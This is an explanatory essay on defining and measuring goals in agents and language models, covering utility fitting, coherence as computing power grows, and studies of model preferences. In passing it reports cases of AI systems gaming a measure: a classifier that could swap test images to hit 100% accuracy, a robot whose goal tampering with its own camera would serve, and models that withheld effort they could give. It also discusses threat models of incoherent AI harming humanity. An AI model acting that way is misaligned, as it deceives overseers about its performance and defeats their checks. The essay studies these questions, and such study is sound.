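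The prior limits how many goal changes we can use to explain a path. In the simplified form that Orseau and colleagues give, each change adds $\ln(t+1)+\ln 4$ to the surprise, which is about 4.4 at step 19. Predicting a move perfectly instead of guessing among four directions reduces the surprise by at most $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. At that stage of the path, a change of goal therefore has to explain at least four moves before the total surprise is lower than it would be with guessing. An agent that changed its goal at every step would look like a device or like noise.

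Devices explain the random path poorly, even though the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the system is a device. Guessing uniformly at every step would give a surprise of $100\ln 4$, or 138.6, which is lower than the surprise under either the agent or the device hypothesis. The method has to divide all its probability between the two even when both are poor explanations, just as a fitting procedure has to select some utility function even when they all fit badly.

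Contrived functions weren't a problem in these experiments because there were only four possible goals, but they become a problem again if we allow every computable utility function. One device program is an interpreter that can run any agent, so if we weight devices by program length alone, describing an agent as a device adds at most the interpreter's length. If we also count devices' running time, Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may look like an agent, because the time their agents spend planning isn't counted. They suggest counting each bit of the utility function's description as two bits. This should exclude functions that merely copy a device, but we can't determine from the system being studied whether each bit should count as two or three.

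### Leaving out the agent's actions

MacDermott and colleagues exclude contrived utility functions without penalising complexity. They let us choose which variables the utility function may depend on, so we can leave out the agent's own actions. If we include the actions and allow any function of them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness measures how much better a utility function predicts the agent than random guessing does. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible about how the mouse behaves. We then choose the policy that best predicts the mouse, which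 here is the one that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. This policy gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

If we don't know the utility function, we take the highest score that any function of the chosen variables achieves. Suppose we offer an agent a random pair from A, B and C, and the agent always follows the cycle. If utility depends only on which option the agent ends up with, the best fit is indifference, as it was with logistic fitting, so the agent scores 0. If utility can also depend on which pair we offered, the agent scores the maximum of 0.69. Our earlier agent with two favourites scores only about 0.05 when utility depends only on the option, because the logistic model fitted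 its choices badly.

A high score doesn't identify a single goal either. Multiplying a utility function by −1 leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as goal-directed with respect to the cheese as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the agent does worse than random, which would distinguish the two mice.

It is harder to separate an agent's means from its ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects some target only through an intermediate variable, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the target. If a mouse's moves affect whether it eats only by changing its position, then some utility function over its position predicts its moves at least as well as any utility function over eating. Choosing the best predictor could lead us to conclude that the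 mouse just wants to be in a certain square.

A similar result appeared in an experiment on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff to avoid and a goal region to reach. As the goal region grew, the agents' scores for the true reward function fell, because it became easier to do well by accident. But their highest score over a broad class of utility functions stayed high. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their actions better than the true reward function did.

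Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise the measure with a case where the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it moves. Random behaviour and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable. They add that when an agent can't affect a goal, zero is the highest possible score, so a score of zero doesn't show that the agent lacks the goal. They also ask how we could tell whether a tennis player wants to win or wants to win in under a certain number of minutes. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score only shows how well a formal model fits a system.

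This conclusion is stronger than the examples support, since the score is definite once we have chosen the variables. But the cycling agent can score 0 or 0.69, depending on whether those variables include the pair on offer. Excluding actions is a form of the restriction to outcomes, and we still have to decide which features of the world to count.

Xu and Rivera's own measure gives incoherent agents low scores for a different reason. They draw a reward function at random and take a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. The score measures how much more likely this procedure is to produce the agent's policy than picking a policy at random. To favour simple goals, they can draw reward functions that are zero almost everywhere. A policy that does well on hardly any reward function scores near zero. But a policy scores highly when it is optimal for many reward functions, which is almost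 the opposite of having a unique goal.

The measure also depends on the environment. When Xu and Rivera made the effects of actions random and drew 10,000 reward functions, the optimal policies were spread roughly evenly over the possible policies. In an environment like that, a policy that pursues a goal would score about the same as one that doesn't.

### Starting with competence

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, suggests measuring an agent's intelligence before looking for its goal. She roughly defines intelligence as the tendency to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as harnessing energy, which help with almost any aim. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to make staples would both gather energy, so we can compare their intelligence without knowing their goals. We then look at how behaviour still differs between agents with the same design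 and equal intelligence. The two machines would behave similarly for a long time and then manufacture different objects, and it is natural to call this a difference in goals.

Taylor gives an example of an agent that starts at a fork, goes left or right, and stays there. The agent stores a value for each place and moves to the destination with the higher value. For the values to be consistent, the start must have the same value as the better destination. We can choose the values of left and right freely, and they determine the value of the start, so these two values are the part of the design that looks like a goal.

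Fitting a utility function is less straightforward when the agent's behaviour contains cycles. If an agent that never moves to a less valuable place goes from A to B to C and back to A, all three places must have the same value. The utility function is then constant across them, which doesn't explain why the agent keeps moving.

Taylor's approach treats some incoherence as a lack of intelligence. If an agent regularly digs a ditch and fills it in again, we would lower our estimate of its intelligence before trying to work out what it wants. We would then compare it with equally wasteful agents of the same design, and the differences between them might not look like goals. Taylor allows for this, and thinks it may be a mistake to assume from the start that something like a mouse's brain has a final goal.

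However, intelligence and goals may be hard to separate. A very impatient agent will neglect to gather energy because it wants results now, so it will seem less intelligent than a patient one. An agent that wants to die as quickly as possible will get a low score however skilfully it does so.

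## What happens as computing power grows

An agent that digs a ditch and fills it in again might stop if it had longer to think, which is the appeal of defining its goal as a limit as computing power grows. Giving the agent more computing power changes its actions, while giving more to the process that fits the utility function only extends the search for an explanation of the same actions.

### A fitter with more power

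Suppose we record what someone drinks at breakfast for 20 days, starting on a Monday. They drink coffee on both Sundays and one Wednesday, and tea on the other 17 days. If we have only enough computing power to fit one utility per drink, we conclude that they prefer tea and made three mistakes. With more computing power, we can let the utilities depend on the day of the week, which leaves one mistake. With still more, we can fit a separate pair of utilities for each date, which leaves none.

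The next day is a Sunday. The function with one number per drink predicts tea, the function with weekdays predicts coffee, and the function with dates predicts nothing, because it has no values for day 21 yet. So with more computing power, the fitter first found a real pattern and then a contrived utility function. Testing each function on choices held out from the fitting would show that the third can't predict them, but as Christiano's argument showed, good prediction doesn't tell us which choices were mistakes.

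A penalty for complexity can stop the drift. Suppose the fitter scores each utility function by taking the length of the shortest program found for it so far and adding 10 bits for each mistake. Lower scores are better. For a fixed set of breakfasts, the best score is a whole number of bits that can only fall as the search goes on. It can't fall below zero, so the fitter eventually stops finding improvements. No general method can determine when this has happened, because a program that is still running might turn out to be a shorter description. The result also depends on how many bits each mistake adds. If each added 1,000 bits, the function with dates could have the lowest score.

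### An agent with more power

Now let the agent's power grow. Option A pays 1, then −2, then 4, then −8, and so on forever, while option B always pays 0. The agent adds up the payoffs for the next $n$ steps and picks the option with the higher total. More computing power means a larger $n$. The total for A is

$$1-2+4-\dots+(-2)^{n-1}=\frac{1-(-2)^n}{3}.$$

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
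|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total from A | 1 | −1 | 3 | −5 | 11 | −21 |
| Choice | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Total from A if each step counts a quarter as much as the one before | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Choice | A | A | A | A | A | A |

Without discounting, the agent picks A when $n$ is odd and B when $n$ is even. At any fixed $n$ it is coherent, because it ranks options by a single number and so can't prefer them in a circle. But the fitted utility function ranks A highest for odd $n$ and B highest for even $n$, however large $n$ gets.

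If each step counts a quarter as much as the one before, the total becomes $1-\tfrac12+\tfrac14-\tfrac18+\dots$, which approaches 2/3. A is then ahead at every $n$, and the fit settles on A. The same happens with any discount factor below one half. At exactly one half, the totals alternate between 1 and 0, so the agent switches between preferring A and being indifferent.

An engineer could easily miss the problem. If each upgrade doubles the agent's horizon, from 2 steps to 4 to 8, the agent picks B every time and seems to have settled. If each upgrade instead adds two steps, from 1 to 3 to 5, it seems to have settled on A. Anyone who defines the agent's goal as a limit therefore has to specify how computing power grows.

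A has no long-run total for the agent's estimates to approach, so it doesn't help to say that the agent's goal was always to collect as much as possible and that only its estimates changed. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) describes a more general failure. If an agent's hypotheses about its environment include all computable functions and its utility function is unbounded, then the expected utility of every policy is undefined, under assumptions that the paper mostly considers plausible. By contrast, a chess program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may choose a different move when that number is increased, but every game ends, so with enough computing power the program would reach the end of every line and its choice would settle.

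A fit can also converge even if the agent never becomes coherent. If an agent follows the cycle through A, B and C at every level of computing power, logistic fitting always yields indifference among the three. So the convergence of the fit and the coherence of powerful agents have to be shown separately.

### Why capable agents might become coherent

If more thinking tends to remove conflicts, an agent with unlimited computing power would at least make coherent choices that we could fit. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is some pressure toward coherence. She accepts Shah's point that a contrived utility function fits any behaviour, but replies that an agent can look coherent while its preferences conflict internally. She compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other is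 stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Both cars stay parked for now, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually.

In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, then saves \$1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying \$6 for a membership without usable morning classes, when it could have had the basic one for \$5. If the program's design contains preferences for money and for better memberships, and it weighs them inconsistently, it has a reason to change, even though we could also describe its behavior by saying that it just likes agreeing to offers.

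Grace describes three ways this pressure could work. The agent might repair its own preferences, its makers or a selection process might favour coherent designs, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She expects an agent that becomes coherent to end up with preferences close to its original ones. For example, an agent that is indifferent between one red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15 is more likely to settle on 12 blue balls than to start wanting to ride a dolphin.

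Even when a small repair would make an agent coherent, its eventual goal can be undetermined. The agent that cycles through A, B and C can become coherent by reversing any one of its three preferences, and each reversal gives it a different favourite. Grace notes that the right way to correct incoherent preferences may not be well defined, and that the result depends on how the agent detects and resolves its conflicts. Two agents that make identical choices today could therefore end up with different goals. Even if someone proved Kosoy's conjecture that intelligent agents have definite goals, the proof wouldn't show which goal an agent will reach.

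Nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is. According to AI Impacts, an agent will correct itself only if it can detect the conflict among its preferences, the likely loss is large enough to matter, it treats the loss as a reason to reform, and it can alter its preferences. An agent may not meet the third condition. If it pays three cents to go round a cycle of swaps, it could conclude that losing three cents is fine, since it approved of every swap. Grace adds that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, as shown by the Allais paradox, in which many people violate the independence axiom across a pair of choices between gambles.

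In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, David Krueger discusses the broader claim that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, where being rational means choosing whatever has the best consequences for their aims. He calls this the convergent rationality thesis. For example, a program that learns to label images and is scored on accuracy could reach 100% by replacing the test images with ones that all have the same label. Krueger says that in his experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't do this even when they have the opportunity. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start to if they had enough capacity and were under enough pressure to improve.

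A commenter on the post explains how a flaw might disappear without the agent recognising it. Suppose an agent is rational except that its makers have wired it to be certain that 51 is prime. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to wire in the same belief, because it assumes that any competent successor will work out that 51 is prime. The successor instead works out that 51 is 3 times 17, so it does not share the flaw.

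### Why they might not

Krueger suspects the strong version of his thesis is wrong. He thinks self-improvement may have limits that an agent can be beyond only if it starts there, just as repeatedly adding 1 to a whole number only ever gives another whole number. His main argument is that rationality is largely a design choice, because engineers can give an agent a short horizon or a false model of its environment, and extra intelligence needn't remove either.

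With a moving horizon, such a flaw can persist however much computing power the agent has. Suppose an agent always looks $n$ steps ahead, and can have either 1 unit of reward in $n$ steps or 5 units in $n+1$ steps. It picks the 1, because the 5 lies beyond its horizon. One step later it can see both, and would give up some reward to switch. Raising $n$ from 3 to 3,000 doesn't fix this, because rewards at 3,000 and 3,001 steps can cause the same reversal. If the agent could rewrite itself at the start, it would want its later self to keep ignoring everything after step $n$. That would make it coherent, but its goal would then depend on the date of the rewrite.

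Coherent choice also takes computation. An agent with 500 options can avoid choosing in a circle by storing one number for each and picking the highest. But if an option is a combination of 30 yes-or-no features that interact, there are over a billion options. Each extra feature doubles that number, and so doubles the computing power needed by an agent that has to evaluate every combination. More capable agents also tend to have more options, so they may rely on shortcuts as much as simple agents do, and the shortcuts may conflict. Krueger mentions physical limits on communication and information processing as a reason to doubt that competition will make agents fully rational.

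### Are smarter systems more coherent?

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure whether AI systems fail more or less consistently as they become more capable. The project grew out of a 2023 survey by one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Participants listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them all by coherence. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

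Sohl-Dickstein told the six people who ranked coherence that it meant, in part, how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour, so they were in effect fitting utility functions by eye. They often disagreed widely, while the five people who ranked intelligence mostly agreed. The average coherence ranking may also reflect how easily people can understand an entity. A sea anemone does very few things, so its behaviour is easy to sum up. A crow might pursue its aims just as steadily, but we understand fewer of its actions.

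For the 2026 paper, the researchers measured AI systems directly. They ran a fixed model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 12, 14, 12 and 14 averages 13, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 1. A model that answers 7, 13, 7 and 13 has no bias and a variance of 9. The paper defines error-incoherence as variance divided by error, which gives 0.1 for the first model and 1 for the second.

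The researchers tested models available in the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. On the same question, a model's longer attempts were about as accurate as its shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. However, an attempt may be long because the model got confused, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning causes the inconsistency.

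Other ways of adding computation had different effects. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers divided the variance by the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models' aim improved faster than their reliability in reaching the right point.

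A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence stayed the same or fell with model size in most of the experiments. For instance, it fell for the Gemma 3 models on four out of five groups of questions. The post also criticises the measure. Because error-incoherence is a ratio, a model that almost never errs can score close to 1 if its few errors are random. A rock would count as extremely coherent because it always does the same thing.

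One of the paper's researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

### Variation is not conflict

Error-incoherence doesn't measure whether an agent's preferences conflict. Suppose the right choices are A over B, B over C and A over C, and an agent always picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Its preferences are circular, but it makes the same error on every run, so its variance is zero and its error-incoherence is also zero, the best possible score.

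Another agent might pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 84% of the time. A logistic model with evenly spaced utilities fits these frequencies almost exactly, so the agent has a single consistent ranking and chooses with some noise. If we score a right choice as 1 and a wrong one as 0, its error-incoherence is about 0.73, which is much worse than the score of the agent with no clear order of preference.

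To detect conflict, we have to compare choices across different pairs of options instead of repeating the same question.

### Utility functions for language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made this comparison for 23 language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked the models to choose between pairs of them, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility function with a relative of the logistic method. It treats the utility of each outcome $x$ as a random quantity that follows a bell curve with average $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$, so that

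$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $P(x\succ y)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ and $\Phi$ is the function that turns a standardised difference into a probability.

The fits became more accurate as the models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% we would expect if a coin toss decided each preference. A rate of 1% would still mean about 207,000 cycles among 500 outcomes, which form about 20.7 million triples. The utilities of different models also became more alike with size. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping training data. If so, the models are converging on something in the text they learned from, not on a goal that any clear thinker would reach.

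To test how models discount delayed rewards, the researchers offered them \$1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. They left out models whose answers gave no consistent discount curve. Among the rest, hyperbolic discounting fitted better as the models got larger, and exponential discounting fitted worse. Although the larger models had fewer cycles in their preferences between outcomes, they moved towards the kind of discounting that can lead an agent to abandon its own plans. The researchers didn't observe any reversals, because they only asked about single moments.

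Two later papers support the finding that models choose fairly coherently. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four subject areas, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models against six conditions from utility theory, including completeness, transitivity and continuity, and found that the models largely met them. But an option's position in the list affected the models' choices, so they didn't treat identical options the same way.

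Even a fit that predicts 94.4% of choices gets about one in 18 wrong. These misses could be noise around a single ranking or real conflicts. Chawla, Thompson and Young devised a test to tell the difference in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time. If it has one ranking and the same kind of noise affects every option, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The researchers asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed fixed.

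This is less direct evidence against the *Utility Engineering* fits than it seems, because those fits let the amount of noise differ between outcomes, so an agent with a single ranking can break the rule. For example, let A, B and C have average utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The agent then picks A over B 92% of the time and B over C 57% of the time, but A over C only 69% of the time. Such a model can't produce a cycle in which the agent usually picks A over B, B over C and C over A, because the option with the higher average utility always wins more than half the time.

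Chawla and colleagues give an example of a cycle. In a dilemma where a runaway car must hit one of two people, the model GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. No single ranking explains all three majority choices, however much random noise there is in the model's answers.

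One proposed explanation for incoherent choices is that the model switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose an agent uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will pick A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though each ranking it uses is consistent. A mixture like this often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed varied with the task, and Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

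It isn't clear that these rankings are goals. Describing OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations took nearly five rankings, even though the populations have one correct order and comparing them doesn't involve values. Those rankings more likely reflect different ways of guessing. The fitting method also became less reliable in tests with five rankings.

A language model's judgements about somebody else's preferences can conflict too. For *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked language models how much a person would pay for various items. If a model's estimates are \$30 for a kettle and \$50 for a toaster, it should also estimate that \$20 would make up for swapping the toaster for the kettle. The researchers concluded that the answers were too inconsistent for any single utility function to summarise faithfully. This is a problem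 for programs that use such answers to act on someone's behalf, but it tells us little about the models' own preferences.

It is also unclear which of a model's actions the fitted function should explain. After fitting several models' utilities, Zhou and Ackerman asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because urging them to make an effort produced work that the judges preferred 76.8% of the time. The work got worse when the outcome was harmful, so the sponsor's offer did have some effect.

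A utility function fitted to the models' choices between outcomes failed to predict how well they worked. This doesn't show that their preferences aren't real, since a translator who prefers one charity to another doesn't necessarily translate better when that charity benefits. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but those answers are still choices between outcomes. If "the agent's actions" include everything it does, we would need a different function, or a better account of how the models turn preferences into effort.

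### Can incoherent agents do great harm?

Hägele and colleagues argue that if capable systems fail inconsistently, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry while the plant melts down. In their view, such a system would still pose dangers, though different ones.

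Krueger replies to a stronger version of the argument, that AI systems would be much less threatening if they lacked rationality. He thinks an AI could threaten humanity without being especially rational. It might spread across the Earth because its behaviour happened to suit the environment extremely well, even if it had no model of the world and made no plans. Or it might resemble a very intelligent person, with many biases but enough ability to outcompete everyone else.

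A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar point about relative power, arguing that orcas starting a civilisation would be much safer with nematode worms as neighbours than with humans, even if nematodes are more coherent. The commenter distinguishes relative coordination, which is how well an agent coordinates its parts compared with how well it could, from how much it coordinates in total. Google probably has worse relative coordination than when it had ten employees, but it can do far more.

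Conflicting goals waste effort, as Grace illustrates with two people who keep swapping places at the wheel, each heading for a different destination, and don't get as far as either would alone. But if an agent becomes ten times as capable while the share of its effort that serves a consistent purpose falls from 80% to 40%, it can still put five times as much effort into that purpose as before. This waste would make agents less dangerous only if their incoherence grew faster than their capability, and none of these measurements compares the two rates.

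## Requiring a coherent goal that people can state

Under the stateable-goal proposal, we don't have to pick a favourite for an agent whose choices conflict, because we can say that it has no goal. But we then need a way to tell which agents do have one. People who favour this approach often run together three demands:

- The agent's behaviour serves one consistent aim.
- The agent contains a representation of that aim.
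- People can recognise the aim and put it into words.

An agent can meet any one of these three requirements without meeting the other two. The table shows this for several programs that play noughts and crosses. Two of them use a neural network that scores final positions, and the positions it scores highly have nothing in common that anyone can name.

| Program | Behaviour serves the aim | Program represents the aim | People can state the aim |
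|---|---|---|---|
| Works out winning moves from the rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Looks up winning moves in a table | yes | no | yes |
| Works out winning moves, but a fault makes it play at random | no | yes | yes |
| Plays for positions the network scores highly | yes | yes | no |
| Looks up moves copied from the network player | yes | no | no |
| Network player with the same fault | no | yes | no |
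| Plays at random, in a box labelled "plays to win" | no | no | yes |

The third program has a representation of winning, but it would be odd to say that it wants to win, since the representation doesn't affect its moves. Bostrom (2012) remarks in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent may "have" a set of motivations only if they are functionally integrated with its decision processes. The second demand therefore makes more sense if the representation must also influence what the agent does.

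### Predicting behaviour in new circumstances

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah compares the first two programs. They make the same moves in every game, so we can't tell them apart from records of their games. But suppose we reverse the rules, so that three in a row loses. The first program reads the new rules and still plays perfectly, while the second keeps making three in a row and loses to any attentive opponent. Shah concludes that when we say an agent has a goal, we mean that we can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal.

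The best argument for requiring a coherent goal that people can state is that it helps us predict what an agent will do next. We can make such predictions if we know that the agent is trying to win, but not from Shah's contrived utility function. To predict an action, we have to know what would serve the goal before we see the agent act, which is hard if nobody can say what the goal is.

Predictable behavior isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal. An agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A" is easy to predict anywhere if we know the names. Shah wants "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with A" not to, but admits that he doesn't know how to draw the line in theory. A commenter suggests that a goal must not depend on how the agent labels things. If we translate the action names from English into German, an agent that wants to win should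 play as before, but the agent that picks names starting with "A" may act completely differently. This test excludes the second agent, but it would also exclude an agent that does care about words, such as a poet who avoids the letter E.

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a harder case. A robot moves forward, sweeps its camera across the scene, and fires a laser at any area where the blue value passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say it wants to destroy blue objects. Alexander then changes the circumstances.

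- A grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. The robot ignores the projector and fires at the hologram, however many times this fails.
- Someone fits a lens that inverts colours. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it fires at yellow objects.
- The robot gets a side module with human-level intelligence. The module understands holograms and is horrified to see the robot shooting at yellow things, but the robot carries on as before.

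Alexander says that changing the goal to "minimise whatever looks blue to the current camera, except in the case of holograms" would be like overfitting a curve. In his view, the robot executes a program and doesn't maximise anything. The people who built it had the goal of minimising blue, perhaps to fight enemies in blue uniforms, and that goal was lost when they turned it into code. This seems right by Shah's criterion, because "it fires at whatever registers as blue" predicts all three results, while "it wants less blue in the world" predicts none.

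The side module also illustrates Bostrom's point that asking an agent what it wants may not help. The module could state a clear goal, and might sincerely believe in it, but the module isn't connected to the laser.

A commenter on the essay imagines a more sophisticated version of the robot, which plans instead of following a fixed rule. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers worlds with fewer blue cells. It behaves just like the original robot, but it has a consistent goal that it represents and acts on, and that we can state. But the real world isn't a flat grid of coloured cells, so we have to translate the goal to say what the robot wants to happen there. We could say that it wants fewer blue objects, less blue light, or fewer blue cells in its own model. Another commenter points out that on the last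 reading, tampering with the camera would serve the goal as well as shooting does. So an agent can meet all three demands and still have no definite goal about the world.

Shah's criterion also doesn't specify which new circumstances count. The first noughts-and-crosses program would fail if we changed the rules without giving it the new ones, and most people who want to win at chess play badly with a fever. Every agent fails in some circumstances, so we have to decide which failures show that the agent lacks the goal and which show only that it is ignorant or ill. The rival proposal was supposed to avoid this problem of separating goals from mistakes.

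### Looking inside the agent

Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who wrote *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, thinks we can't solve these problems with behaviour alone. In a comment on Grace's post, he objects that a purely behavioural definition of utility maximisation applies to every agent. Grace's reply to Shah relied on the agent's internal preferences, but she suggests that a preference is something that tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. Ngo points out that this also defines preferences by behaviour.

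Ngo compares utility to the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about the game, such as that having more points is always better. People also die if they take too much damage, but that doesn't mean they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replies that proving doctors should use health points to decide which patients to treat first would be a big advance, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agrees that the points could help with that, but not with designing an artificial liver, because they don't describe cells or metabolism. Similarly, a fitted utility function may predict choices between outcomes without explaining how the agent's goals work.

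In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo proposes goal-models as an alternative to utility functions. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" because they give every possible world a number, usually based on a few simple features. He calls goal-models "local but deep" because they describe an ideal in detail but may contain little information about worlds far from it.

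An architect who wants to build a great cathedral may have a rich idea of how its parts should fit together, and can see which changes would bring a design closer to it. But the architect may have no answer when asked whether a 30% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 50% chance of another. This violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function represents the architect's preferences exactly, but it would be strange to say that the architect has no goal. Ngo also mentions a rocket that keeps correcting its course towards a target without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction.

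Goal-models therefore weaken the link between having a goal and being coherent under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Ngo compares a world-model to a parliament, whose members disagree and bargain until they produce a law, and he expects conflicts within a model to be resolved mostly locally. An agent could then contain a goal-model even if parts of it disagree. A commenter adds that goal-models might help an agent whose picture of the world turns out to be wrong, like the robot with the grid, because the agent could use a detailed account of how its values fit together to repair them.

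This is hard to test, since Ngo calls the idea "inchoate" and says he doesn't know what a world-model is. He also notes that early AI research tried to map the concepts inside a mind onto mathematical formulas and failed badly. So for now, goal-models are a reason to doubt that a utility function is the right form for a goal, but they don't provide a replacement definition.

Researchers can examine some representations directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model that moves around a grid towards a goal square. The researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones, then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves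 long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

The researchers conclude that we need to look inside an agent as well as at its behaviour. The results support this. However, a map that includes the goal square doesn't show that the agent wants to go there, because an agent trying to avoid the square would need the same map. The plans are better evidence, since they show where the agent is heading. Even so, the researchers knew what to look for because they had chosen the goal.

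A definition can also demand too much. Shah points out that many humans are goal-directed even though they have no goal "baked into the brain" that they consult when they choose. If having a goal requires an explicit representation, and brains turn out not to contain any, then people don't have goals. Bostrom's requirement is easier to meet, because motivations can affect an agent's decisions without being stored in any particular place.

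### Goals that are easy to state and goals that aren't

Being able to state a goal doesn't guarantee that any agent could pursue it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* gives the example of an agent that wants the SHA512 hash of a complete digital description of the universe to be zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that turns any piece of data into a string of 512 bits, called a hash, and changing the data even slightly scrambles the whole hash. Nobody could work out how to achieve this goal, even for an enormous reward. If such an agent existed, we couldn't distinguish its behaviour from that of an agent acting at random. The page also gives the example of wanting the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd, which no behaviour could achieve.

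An agent could achieve a smaller version of the hash goal. Suppose it writes ordinary documents, but adds a line of gibberish to the end of each one so that the document's hash starts with 20 zero bits. This takes about a million tries per document. Someone who had never heard of hashes would see a competent writer with a pointless habit, but anyone who checked the hashes of ten documents would find a pattern with a probability of about one in $10^{60}$ of arising by chance. If a goal has to be one that people can state, then an alien that left such documents on Earth in 1900 had no goal when it wrote them, and acquired one decades later when people invented the hash function. It seems more natural to say that the alien had the goal all along and we didn't know.

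The same problem can arise with ordinary planning. A chess novice who sees a grandmaster give up a queen for nothing may think the move is a blunder, even though it leads to checkmate six moves later. If we require behaviour to look coherent to observers, an agent that plans better may look less coherent, like the crow in the 2023 coherence survey, to anyone who plans less well. Bostrom also warns that an artificial mind might have no clear equivalent of beliefs and desires, in which case we would lack words for how it decides as well as for its goal.

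Even familiar goals can be hard to state. We can say "human well-being" in two words, but only because the listener already has roughly the same idea. Explaining it to someone who didn't would take a very long list, and we would probably still leave things out. A goal can have a short name without being simple, so a definition that requires goals to be simple might exclude the ones people care about most.

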